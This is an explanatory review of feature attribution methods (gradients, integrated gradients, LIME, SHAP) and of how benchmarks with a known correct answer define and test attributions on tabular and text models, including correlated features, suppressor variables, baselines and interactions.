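# Ground-truth benchmarks for feature attribution on tabular and text models

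## Feature attribution and the need for a known answer

Feature attribution methods explain a machine-learning model's prediction by scoring how much each input feature contributed to it. The list of scores is called an attribution. The features are the columns in a table, or the tokens (words or parts of words) in a text. Data scientists use attributions to debug models and to explain a model's decisions to customers and managers. On ordinary data, nobody knows the correct scores, so researchers can't check a method's output against them. They have therefore built benchmarks with a ground truth, meaning an attribution or a set of relevant features that is treated as correct.

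For example, a lender's model might score loan applications from three columns: monthly income in thousands, number of open loans, and years in the current job. One applicant has the values 3, 2 and 1 and scores 0.6, while an average applicant scores 1.0. An attribution of the score might be +0.2 for income, −0.3 for open loans and −0.3 for years in the job. These add up to −0.4, the difference between this applicant's score and the average applicant's.

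For text, the list of scores is longer. Suppose a model classifies the sentence "The plot is thin but the acting is superb" as a positive film review. An attribution might give "superb" +0.5, "thin" −0.3, "but" +0.1 and every other word a score near zero. Software usually displays these scores by colouring the words.

Both examples are local attributions, because each explains one prediction. A global attribution describes a feature's importance over a whole dataset. Permutation feature importance, a common global method, shuffles one column's values among the rows and measures how much worse the model then performs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, point out that a feature can matter globally but not for a particular prediction, or the reverse. For instance, a past bankruptcy might decide a few applications even though it is irrelevant to most.

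### How the methods compute their scores

In the formulas below, $f(x)$ is the model's output for the input $x$, and $x_i$ is the value of feature $i$.

The **gradient** method takes the slope of the output with respect to each feature:

$$\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

This is the rate at which the output would change if feature $i$ changed very slightly and everything else stayed the same. That makes sense for income, but for a column that holds only 0 or 1, such as "has gone bankrupt", the slope describes a change that no applicant can undergo. Words also can't change by small amounts. A language model first turns each token into a vector of numbers, its embedding, so the gradient for one token is also a vector. To get a single score, researchers often take the vector's length (its L2 norm), which is never negative.

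Slopes can also miss a feature that matters. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so the gradient method gives $x$ no credit, even though $x$ is the only input and moving it from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1.

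**Gradient times input** multiplies the slope by the feature's value:

$$x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

In a linear model, gradient times input is the weight times the feature's value, which is the feature's term in the sum. For a token, it is the dot product of the gradient and the embedding, which can be negative. It has the same problem as the gradient alone in regions where the model's output is flat, because the gradient there is zero and so is its product with any value.

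**Integrated gradients**, the method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed, avoids this by looking at more than one point. The user picks a baseline $x'$, an input whose values stand for "feature absent". The method then averages the slope along the straight line from the baseline to the real input, and multiplies by the distance travelled:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

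In the flat example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average slope is one half and the distance is 2, so $x$ receives a score of 1. In general, the scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, a program replaces the integral with an average over a number of steps, which Sundararajan and colleagues report takes 20 to 300 gradient computations. For text, the baseline may be a vector of zeros or the embedding of a special mask token, and the formula does not determine which to use.

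**LIME**, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, needs no gradients, only the ability to run the model. It makes many altered copies of the input, each with a random subset of words or columns switched off, and records the model's output on every copy. It then fits a simple linear model $g$ to those outputs, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original:

$$\min_g \; \sum_{m} \pi_x(z_m)\,\big[f(z_m) - g(m)\big]^2 + \Omega(g)$$

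Here $m$ is a list of ones and zeros recording which features are on, $z_m$ is the altered copy, and $\pi_x(z_m) = \exp(-D(x,z_m)^2/\sigma^2)$ shrinks as the distance $D$ from the original grows. The penalty $\Omega$ limits the size of $g$, for instance to at most $K$ words. The coefficients of $g$ are the attribution, which depends on the number of copies, the width $\sigma$, and what replaces a feature that is off.

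**SHAP**, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows a rule that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a joint payoff among players. With $N$ as the set of all $d$ features, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in $S$ are present. The bracket is the change in output when feature $i$ is added to them. The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$ in a random ordering of all the features. So the Shapley value is the average effect of adding feature $i$ over all orderings.

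Lundberg and Lee define $v(S)$ as the model's expected output given the known values of the features in $S$. They prove that, once $v$ is fixed, Shapley values are the only additive scores that meet three conditions, including that the scores account exactly for the prediction. The proof leaves the choice of $v$ open, and Sarpong and Commey (2026), in the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, say this choice is often the most consequential one. An exact calculation needs $v$ for all $2^d$ subsets, which they say is generally infeasible beyond about 20 features. KernelSHAP instead fits a LIME-style regression on a sample of subsets, with weights that would yield the exact Shapley values if it used every subset.

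### Different scores for the same prediction

Suppose the loan model's score is 0.5 + 0.2 × income − 0.3 × open loans + 0.1 × years in the job. Suppose also that the columns are independent and that the average applicant has an income of 2, 1 open loan and 4 years in the job.

| Method | Income | Open loans | Years in job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | +0.2 | −0.3 | +0.1 |
| Gradient times input | +0.6 | −0.6 | +0.1 |
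| Integrated gradients, baseline of zeros | +0.6 | −0.6 | +0.1 |
| Integrated gradients, average applicant as baseline | +0.2 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| SHAP | +0.2 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

The arithmetic is correct in every row, but the applicant's one year in the job counts in their favor in three rows and against them in two, because one year is better than none and worse than four. Even in a model this simple, the sign of a score depends on what the applicant is compared with.

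The methods disagree on more complicated functions even when they share a baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$, the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Along the straight line from baseline to input, $x_1$ is always the smaller, so integrated gradients gives it all the credit. The Shapley formula instead switches the features from their baseline values to their input values one at a time, in each possible order. The first switch leaves the output at 0 and the second raises it to 1, so each feature gets one half. They concede that preferring either answer "seems somewhat subjective". *GRANITE* (2026), a framework for finding where explanations agree, identifies the handling of such interactions and of correlated features as main sources of disagreement.

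On a real language model, the differences between methods are obvious. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) applied four methods to one film-review sentence and a sentiment classifier built on BERT, a widely used language model. The gradient's L2 norm gave the token "eastwood" the highest score in the sentence, integrated gradients gave it a middling score, and gradient times input and LIME gave it the lowest. A developer who suspected that the model associated actors' names with a verdict could not tell whether this sentence supported the suspicion. Some of the disagreement comes from the definitions. An L2 norm cannot be negative but the other three scores can, so a token with a strong negative effect could rank first by one method and last by another. Filippova and Ebert's (2022) blog post about the work, also titled *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*,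 shows LIME giving the same word a middling score. LIME relies on random samples and adjustable settings, which may account for the change.

The "eastwood" example is not unusual. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often run into conflicting explanations of the same prediction. One recalled a loan denial in which bankruptcy counted towards the denial in one explanation and against it in another. The team also compared six explanation methods. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, a dataset with seven features about criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on multiple defendants, meaning that they tended to order the features in opposite ways. Disagreement was generally stronger on German Credit, which has twenty features about loan applicants.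 It was severe on news articles, where most pairs of methods had fewer than a tenth of their top 11 words in the same position.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and the limits of agreement

We can't call one of these attributions better than another until we decide what an attribution should be good at. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate two qualities that researchers had often confused. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, which for an attribution means how well it matches the reasons they themselves would give.

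An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, and vice versa. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions, because they would trust the model when the highlights looked sensible and doubt it when they looked odd. But they would still learn nothing about how the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case for a judge who reads a model's forecast of reoffending.

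Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) argue in *Order in the Court* that, without an external ground truth, a rank correlation between attribution methods shows only whether their rankings are similar. They examined the practice of using agreement between methods as a test of faithfulness, comparing five methods, including LIME, integrated gradients and two versions of SHAP, on film reviews and sentence pairs. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The average was 0.43 for an older recurrent network and only 0.11 for DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT. They did not conclude from this that most of the methods fail on DistilBERT. A few strongly worded tokens usually settle whether a review is positive, and no one can say how the remaining tokens should rank, so several rankings may be equally faithful.

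*XALIGN* (2026), a study of visual tools for comparing explanations, is more favourable to agreement. It treats convergence between methods as a practical sign that an explanation is not an artifact of one technique, while granting that convergence does not prove the learned relationship correct. That is reasonable, but the strength of this evidence depends on how independent the methods are, because methods that share an assumption will also share the errors it causes. Two of the three methods *XALIGN* compares, KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP (a fast algorithm for tree-based models), estimate Shapley values. Krishna and colleagues likewise found that gradient times input and integrated gradients agreed strongly and consistently on COMPAS, which is unsurprising because, with a baseline of zeros, the two methods differ only in whether they average the slope.

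An expert's expectations are also an unreliable test of an attribution. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was 94% accurate on held-out data. LIME gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". Anyone who knew the subject would have called that attribution wrong. But "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The classifier had learned an accidental pattern in the message headers, and the attribution was useful because it looked odd. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) observe in *Unifying VXAI*, a review of evaluation methods, that a surprising explanation may come from a flawed model or a flawed method, and that a person looking at it cannot tell which.

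The opposite error is to accept a faulty explanation because it looks right. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of an image classifier with random numbers, layer by layer, and recomputed its attributions. The plain gradient changed, as it should, but guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients during the backward pass, did not change at all. With integrated gradients and gradient times input, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, although the signs of the scores were scrambled.

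Even an expert who fully understands the data may not know which features a given model uses. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports 93,510 comparisons, over 24 datasets, between models that made the same predictions. Models of different families could still receive different attributions. It seems at least as likely that some of these models use different columns as that the attribution methods are wrong, since two models can agree on every row of a dataset and differ on other inputs. The different attributions would count against the methods under an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg find in the literature, that models reason alike if they predict alike.

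In practice people fall back on judgement. When Krishna and colleagues showed conflicting explanations to 25 users, 32% of the reasons for choosing one were about how well it fitted intuition, and 33% were about the method's reputation or theory. In a follow-up study, *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) recommend having people check whether explanations match human intuition for the use at hand. Jacovi and Goldberg reject human judgement in any test of faithfulness, arguing that people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. The recommendation is sound for testing plausibility, but Jacovi and Goldberg have the better argument about faithfulness, as the newsgroup classifier shows.

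### Three ways to obtain a known answer

Researchers can avoid the problem by fixing the answer before they run any attribution method. One way is to invent a table and compute each row's label from a chosen function, so the researcher knows which columns matter. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) describes such explanations as available "by design". They give data truth, the features that determine the labels, which is distinct from model truth, the features the model uses. *XAI-Units* (2025), a set of small tests for attribution methods, notes that the two are not guaranteed to match when the trained model is imperfect.

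Another approach is to plant a cue in real text. Bastings and colleagues inserted made-up tokens that determined the label, and confirmed that the model had learned to use them before scoring any attribution method.

The remaining way is to have annotators read a text and mark the words that justify its label. The benchmark then compares each attribution with these marks, known as a rationale. This works on real, unmodified text, but it measures plausibility, because the marks show why a person would choose the label, and the model may have chosen it for a different reason.

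## What counts as the correct attribution for a single feature

For images, researchers can often mark the correct answer as a region of the picture. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, cut objects such as dogs and backpacks out of photographs and pasted them into scenes such as bedrooms and cornfields. They trained one classifier to name the object and another to name the scene. When they removed the objects, the object classifier fell to chance and the scene classifier did slightly better. The object's pixels therefore matter much more to the object classifier than to the scene classifier, and an attribution method should score them higher for the object classifier.

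In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) placed T-shaped and L-shaped blocks on noisy backgrounds and treated the blocks' pixels as the correct answer. One of their scores measures how far an attribution's importance would have to move across the image to reach those pixels, so a method loses only a little for highlighting the area just beside a block.

The distance between two columns in a table has no meaning. Income may be next to open loans in a spreadsheet, but only because someone put the columns in that order, so a method that picks the wrong column gets no partial credit for picking an adjacent one. For this reason, *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, which covers images, time series and tables, uses only two of its three scores for tables.

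Removing a feature is also harder in a table than in an image. Yang and Kim could remove a dog from an image by restoring the scene behind it, but an applicant's income has no background to restore. A researcher can replace a numeric value with the feature's average, but a category such as type of housing has no average and no natural zero.

Deleting a word to measure its contribution also changes how the rest of the sentence reads. In "The acting is not bad", deleting "not" leaves a fluent sentence with the opposite verdict, while deleting "bad" leaves a fragment. The model's output will probably change in both cases, but the change doesn't isolate what the deleted word contributed.

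### Sets, rankings and amounts

Answer keys differ in how much they specify. Clark and colleagues use a set of relevant features as their answer key, without claiming how much each matters. They add that a model might need only some of the blocks' pixels, and that they would consider it equally correct.

Yang and Kim use a ranking because they don't know exactly how important any object is. To get a finer ranking, they pasted a dog into every image of one scene class, then two, and so on up to all ten. The dog reveals less about the class as more classes contain it, so its score should generally fall from one model to the next.

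In *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*, Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021) treat a feature's correct attribution as a signed amount, its true Shapley value. They generate tables from known distributions, calculate these values for a model's predictions, and compare each method's scores with them.

For the loan applicant from the previous section, the correct set of features is income, open loans and years in the job. The correct ranking by size ties open loans and years in the job, ahead of income. The correct amounts, relative to the average applicant, are +0.2 for income and −0.3 for each of the other two. An attribution with every sign reversed would pass a test based on the set but fail one based on the amounts.

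Answer keys can also conflict. An applicant with exactly average income should receive a score of zero for income, even though the model uses income for everyone. A benchmark that requires a non-zero score for every feature the model uses would count this as a mistake.

### Two Shapley values for one prediction

Attribution amounts are harder to define when columns are correlated. Suppose a model computes $f(x) = x_1$ and ignores $x_2$. Both columns follow a standard normal distribution, and their correlation is 0.8. The model outputs 1 for the input (1, 1), and its average output is 0.

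The Shapley formula requires $v(S)$, the model's output when only the features in $S$ are known. The **interventional** version fixes the known features and draws the others from their usual distribution, as if they were independent of the known ones:

$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big]$$

The **conditional** version, which some papers call observational, draws the others from the rows that match the known values:

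$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

Here $\bar S$ is the set of unknown features. The versions differ in only one row of the calculation:

| Known features | Interventional $v$ | Conditional $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 0.8 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

If we know only that $x_2$ is 1, the expected value of $x_1$ is 0.8 because the two are correlated. The Shapley value of $x_2$ averages its effect when it is added first and when it is added second. In the interventional version this is ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0, which leaves 1 for $x_1$. In the conditional version it is ½(0.8 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.4, which leaves 0.6 for $x_1$. The two attributions are therefore (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.4), and the second gives credit to a feature the model does not use.

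Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, regard it as an error to credit a feature that cannot affect the model's output. They want attributions to satisfy a rule called Dummy, which gives such a feature zero. They trained a linear model on records of 442 diabetes patients, and it used only three of the ten columns, but conditional Shapley values also credited the other seven. In a fairness audit, such scores could make a model appear to use a column that it ignores.

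Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, reach the same conclusion through a causal argument. A model's inputs cause its output, however the features they represent affect one another in the world. To find the effect of $x_2$, we should therefore change its input value and hold the other inputs fixed. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with conditional expectations and used interventional ones as a convenient approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that the approximation is correct and that attempts to improve it would make SHAP worse.

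The main objection to interventional values is that they rely on impossible inputs. If a model uses height and weight, the calculation may include the model's prediction for a two-metre adult who weighs 40 kilograms. The training data contain nobody like that, so the prediction may be arbitrary, yet it affects the attribution scores for ordinary people.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the right version of the Shapley value depends on the application. In their first case, a model of loan defaults, they ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, then replaced as many as ten of them with their averages, one at a time. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This supports their recommendation of the interventional version less than it seems, because the test and the method measure nearly the same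 thing. In a linear model with weights $\beta_i$ and feature averages $\mu_i$, the interventional Shapley value is $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, which is exactly how much the output falls when feature $i$ moves to its average.

Their second case used real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response, which was the sum of 40 of the genes plus noise. They fitted a Lasso model, a linear model that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the interventional ranking, because it gave some credit to genes that the model had dropped. But the interventional ranking also improved when they replaced Lasso with Elastic Net, which spreads its weights over correlated features. Fitting Elastic Net took seconds, while the conditional ranking took hours.

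In the gene experiment, the data truth is the 40 genes that determine the response. In the loan case, the interventional values give the model truth. Conditional Shapley values are useful for finding data truth, but they can differ from it. If the label in the first example is also $x_1$, the data truth is $x_1$ alone, but the conditional values still give 40% of the credit to $x_2$.

The two versions give the same values when the columns are independent. Otherwise, conditional values are hard to estimate from real data. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that if none of a row's values appears in any other row, conditioning on any one of them leaves only that row, so every feature gets the same score. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem because they know the distribution that generated their tables, and their benchmark offers both versions.

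In *ExplainerPFN*, Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026) consider a rejected loan applicant who has no access to the lender's model. Their system, trained on synthetic tables and models, estimates Shapley values from only a table of inputs and predictions. They describe the result as true to the data, because predictions alone don't determine a model's Shapley values. That is a reasonable target without access to the model, but the applicant wants to know what this lender's model did, and the system can only estimate what similar models tend to do.

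### Suppressor variables

In the loan and gene cases, a feature that the model needs is also informative about the label. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, use an example, which Haufe and other co-authors introduced in 2014, where this isn't so. The label $z$ is either 1 or −1, and $s$ is noise that is independent of it. The columns are

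$$x_1 = z + s, \qquad x_2 = s$$

Suppose feature $x_1$ contains a signal $z$ plus interference, and $x_2$ contains only the interference. The best model, $f(x) = x_1 - x_2 = z$, always predicts the label correctly, but $x_2$ alone predicts it no better than chance. Statisticians call $x_2$ a suppressor variable because the model uses it to suppress the interference in $x_1$.

Take a row with $z = 1$ and $s = 2$, so that the input is (3, 2) and the output is 1. The interventional Shapley values are 3 and −2. Now suppose that $s$ is normal with a standard deviation of 2. The expected label is 0 given only $x_2$, and $\tanh(3/4)$, or about 0.64, given only $x_1 = 3$, so the conditional Shapley values are about 0.82 and 0.18. The suppressor's score is negative in the first version and positive in the second, but nonzero in both. Wilming and colleagues derive formulas for a more general form of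 the problem, and find that LIME, integrated gradients, the plain gradient and permutation importance also give the suppressor a nonzero score.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, consider this a failure. They propose that a method should give a feature non-zero importance only if the feature is statistically associated with the label, which they call the statistical association property. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) had already built a benchmark on this definition of importance. The 2024 paper gives the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure varies with age, so a good model uses age to adjust the reading, and an attribution may then lead a doctor to think that age predicts the disease.

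Their argument is strongest where someone will act on the scores. If a hiring model gives weight to an applicant's sex, it may be using sex to predict performance, or it may be removing the effect of sex from another column. A regulator would want to know which, but the score doesn't show this. *Feature salience* (2026) makes the same point about a watermark in an image, which could be a shortcut or a suppressor. A test that removes features wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the model makes more mistakes without $x_2$, so the test would confirm that $x_2$ is important.

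But zero is the wrong score for a developer who wants to know which columns can be deleted, because the model uses $x_2$ and fails without it. Haufe and colleagues accept that developers, doctors and regulators ask different questions, and that no single explanation can answer them all.

Many methods also can't satisfy the association criterion on every dataset. Suppose that in another dataset $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent and the label is their difference. The best model is again $x_1 - x_2$, but now both columns are associated with the label. The gradient depends only on the function, so it is the same in both datasets. It can't satisfy the criterion in the earlier dataset without missing a relevant column in this one. A low score on such a benchmark therefore shows that the method lacks information about the data, not that it has misdescribed the model.

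A method that uses the data can do better. Pattern, a method Haufe and colleagues favour, takes the covariance between each feature and the model's output. In the example, this is 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. However, Pattern considers one feature at a time, so it can miss features that are informative only in combination, as in the XOR function of the next section.

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, try to keep the combinations without crediting suppressors. In their example, a patient eats breakfast before a blood glucose test for diabetes. The reading is 85, plus 0.4 for each gram of carbohydrate, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise with a standard deviation of 10. They assume that 15% of patients have diabetes. At a reading of 140, the probability of diabetes is about 93% after 60 grams of carbohydrate and about 2% after 100 grams, because the larger breakfast accounts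 for most of the rise. Conditional Shapley values therefore count a large breakfast as evidence against diabetes. This is correct for interpreting the test, but it would be absurd to conclude that breakfast prevents the disease.

The alternative, cc-Shapley, treats the other features as values that someone has set, so they no longer carry information about their causes. A glucose level set by hand is not evidence of what the patient ate or whether the patient is ill, so carbohydrate gets an attribution of zero. To use this method, the user must know which features cause which, and real datasets seldom include that information.

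The table below puts the three positions side by side, with the label in the first example taken to be $x_1$.

| Question | Answer key | $f = x_1$, input (1, 1) | $f = x_1 - x_2$, input (3, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How does the model use the values entered? | Interventional Shapley values | 1 and 0 | 3 and −2 |
| How does learning each value change the output we expect? | Conditional Shapley values | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.82 and 0.18 |
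| Which features are informative about the label on their own? | Statistical association | Both | Only $x_1$ |

Under the association criterion, attributing importance to $x_2$ is correct in the example where the model ignores it and incorrect in the example where the model needs it. Interventional values are the better ground truth for a benchmark of faithfulness because they depend on what the model does with its inputs. The association criterion suits a benchmark for scientific discovery.

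### The effect of the baseline

Even interventional values depend on a comparison. Sundararajan and Najmi describe a version, Baseline Shapley, that replaces every unknown feature with its value in a single chosen row $x'$:

$$v(S) = f(x_S;\, x'_{N\setminus S})$$

In a linear model, the attribution for feature $i$ is its weight times $(x_i - x'_i)$, where $x'_i$ is the feature's baseline value. The benchmark's correct attributions therefore depend on a baseline too. *XAI-Units* uses zero unless it specifies another baseline, on the grounds that people usually consider zero neutral. If a researcher runs SHAP with the average row as its baseline and compares the result with the benchmark's attributions, SHAP will look inaccurate even if its attributions are correct for the baseline it used.

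A baseline of zero is often less neutral than it looks. Suppose a linear model uses temperature, and the temperature is 20°C. With a baseline of 0°C, the score reflects a difference of 20 degrees Celsius. In Fahrenheit, the same temperature is 68°F, and a baseline of 0°F gives a difference equal to about 38 degrees Celsius, so the change of units nearly doubles the score. Sundararajan and Najmi require that a change of units leave the attribution unchanged, which holds only if the user converts the baseline too.

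Many data scientists rescale each column to have a mean of zero before training, so a baseline of zero represents the average row. This may explain why such rescaling was among the most accurate options for most methods in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024), a simulation study. A suitable baseline could correct for other scalings. The study also shows that someone could choose a baseline to make a favoured feature look important. *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* (2021) compared common baselines on several tabular datasets and found that none was best everywhere.

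*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework* tries to avoid the choice. It allows each feature only a fixed number of levels, lowers one feature by one level, and takes the change in the model's output as the correct score. An advantage is that the altered row is always valid. But the method still compares the actual value with another one, just below it, and the resulting score is close to a slope. Like the gradient in the earlier loan example, it would count one year in the job in the applicant's favour.

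A baseline of zeros is harder to defend for categorical features. One-hot encoding turns a category into numbers by giving each possible value its own column, with a 1 in the column that applies and 0 in the rest. Suppose a loan model adds 0.1 for renting, 0.4 for owning and 0.3 for living with family. With a baseline of zeros, which describes an applicant with no housing status, an owner's housing attribution is +0.4. Adding 0.1 to the model's constant term and subtracting 0.1 from each category's weight leaves the output unchanged for every possible applicant, but lowers the owner's attribution to +0.3. If the baseline is a renter, the attributions for the owner's housing columns add up to +0.3 in both models.

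*BASED-XAI* (2022) replaces a categorical feature's value only with another valid category, and uses the most common one when it needs a fixed replacement. It also adds up the scores of the feature's columns to rank the feature as a whole. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) warns that adding up Shapley values this way does not generally give the original feature's Shapley value.

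Suppose a model awards one point if the "own" column is 1, the "rent" column is 0 and the applicant has a permanent contract. The baseline is a renter without a permanent contract, and the applicant is an owner with one. If we switch the columns separately, the point requires three changes, so each gets one third of the credit and housing gets two thirds in total. If we switch housing as a single feature, the point requires two changes, so housing gets one half. The second calculation is better because the first includes applicants who both own and rent.

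For text, the two usual baselines, mask tokens and vectors of zeros, both have drawbacks. BERT learned language by guessing masked words, so a mask may prompt it to infer a word from the context instead of treating the word as absent. A vector of zeros avoids that association but corresponds to no word the model has read. Sarpong and Commey mention a paraphrase of the sentence as another possible reference. This keeps the text natural, but the score depends on the wording: "good" counts in a film's favour if the paraphrase replaces it with "passable", and against it if the replacement is "superb". Benchmarks that insert a deciding token or use human highlights can avoid specifying how much each word contributes, because their answer key is a set of words.

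## Correct attribution when features interact

Two features interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. For example, the rule in the previous section awards a point to owners with a permanent contract, so owning a home adds no point under that rule without the contract. An attribution has only one score per feature, so every method has to divide joint effects among the features. A benchmark that includes interactions has to specify which division is correct.

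### AND, OR and XOR

Suppose a lender's model uses two binary features: whether the applicant has a guarantor ($x_1$) and whether they have savings ($x_2$). An AND model outputs 1, for approval, if both features are 1. An OR model does so if at least one is 1, and an XOR ("exclusive or") model if exactly one is. XOR would be an odd lending rule, but negation in text works this way. A review that calls a film "good" or "not bad" is positive, and one that calls it "bad" or "not good" is negative, so neither the adjective nor the "not" determines the sentiment alone.

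An applicant with both a guarantor and savings has the input (1, 1), where 0 would mean that a feature is absent. The simplest test is to remove one feature and measure how far the output falls. In the AND model, removing either feature lowers the output from 1 to 0, so each scores 1. In the OR model, removing either feature changes nothing because the other is enough for approval, so each scores 0, even though the applicant would lose the loan if both were removed.

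Shapley values avoid this problem because they also count what a feature adds when the other is absent.

| Model | Effect when added first | Effect when added second | Shapley value of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| OR | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| XOR | 1 | −1 | 0 |

But AND and OR now have the same attribution, so an applicant who sees (0.5, 0.5) can't tell whether they would lose the loan without the guarantor. XOR gets zero for both features, which a reader would normally take to mean that the model ignores them.

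Other methods can't do better without giving up one of two properties that people want from an attribution. The first is that the scores account for the whole change in output from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so they must add up to 1 for AND and OR and to 0 for XOR. The second is that interchangeable features get equal scores. The two features are interchangeable in all three functions, so each must get half the total, as in the table.

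A different baseline does separate AND from OR. Suppose we replace each absent feature with the toss of a fair coin and take the average output:

| Model | Neither known | One known | Both known | Shapley value of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.375 |
| OR | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 0.125 |
| XOR | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.25 |

For AND, the calculation is ½(0.5 − 0.25) + ½(1 − 0.5) = 0.375. The scores are higher than for OR because a random applicant is less likely to pass an AND rule, so the gap between this applicant's output and the average is larger. Neither rule's scores show that the features interact. The model $0.5 + 0.25x_1 + 0.25x_2$ has no interaction, but like OR, it outputs 1 for this applicant and 0.75 on average, and its Shapley values are 0.125 each.

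XOR is also a problem for the association criterion from the previous section. If both columns are fair coins, knowing one of them leaves the probability that the label is 1 at one half. Neither column alone is associated with the label, so the criterion requires a score of zero for both, although together they determine the label.

### A benchmark of Boolean functions

Tritscher, Ring and colleagues (2020) built a benchmark from functions of this kind in *Evaluation of Post-hoc XAI Approaches Through Synthetic Tabular Data*. They wanted to detect fraud in business records, where many columns are categories and people can't judge an explanation by eye as they can with an image. According to the University of Würzburg's *XAI Evaluation Datasets* page, each dataset has 12 binary columns and 4,096 rows, one for every possible combination of values. The first few columns determine the label,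 for instance as the XOR of columns 1 and 2, and the rest have no effect. An extra column lists the relevant features for each row.

The correct attribution changes from row to row because relevance is defined locally. According to the summary in *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae* (Armoni-Friedmann, Chockler and Kelly, 2025), a feature is relevant if it is decisive for the part of the formula it belongs to. In "true AND false", the false input is relevant because changing it would make the result true. The true input is irrelevant in that row because changing it would leave the result false, but it would be relevant in "true AND true".

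In *Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (University of Würzburg, 2020), Tritscher and colleagues trained a neural network on each function until it was 100% accurate. Because the data contained every possible row, the network and the function then agreed on every input. They counted an attribution as correct only if the highest-scoring features were exactly the relevant ones. Many of the eight methods they tested failed even on plain XOR. Most methods did better on linear functions, but their accuracy fell quickly as those functions became more complex.

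Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues later repeated the experiment with a partly different set of methods. The table gives the share of rows in which each method picked out exactly the relevant features. The last column gives results for a function of four features, $(x_1 \text{ XOR } x_2) \text{ AND } (x_3 \text{ XOR } x_4)$.

| Method | AND | OR | XOR | XOR AND XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-ReX | 99% | 99% | 100% | 64% |
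| DeepLift | 96% | 81% | 83% | 73% |
| Shapley values | 88% | 88% | 69% | 54% |
| Gradient | 84% | 74% | 68% | 77% |
| Gradient times input | 14% | 64% | 20% | 31% |
| KernelSHAP | 7% | 5% | 2% | 1% |

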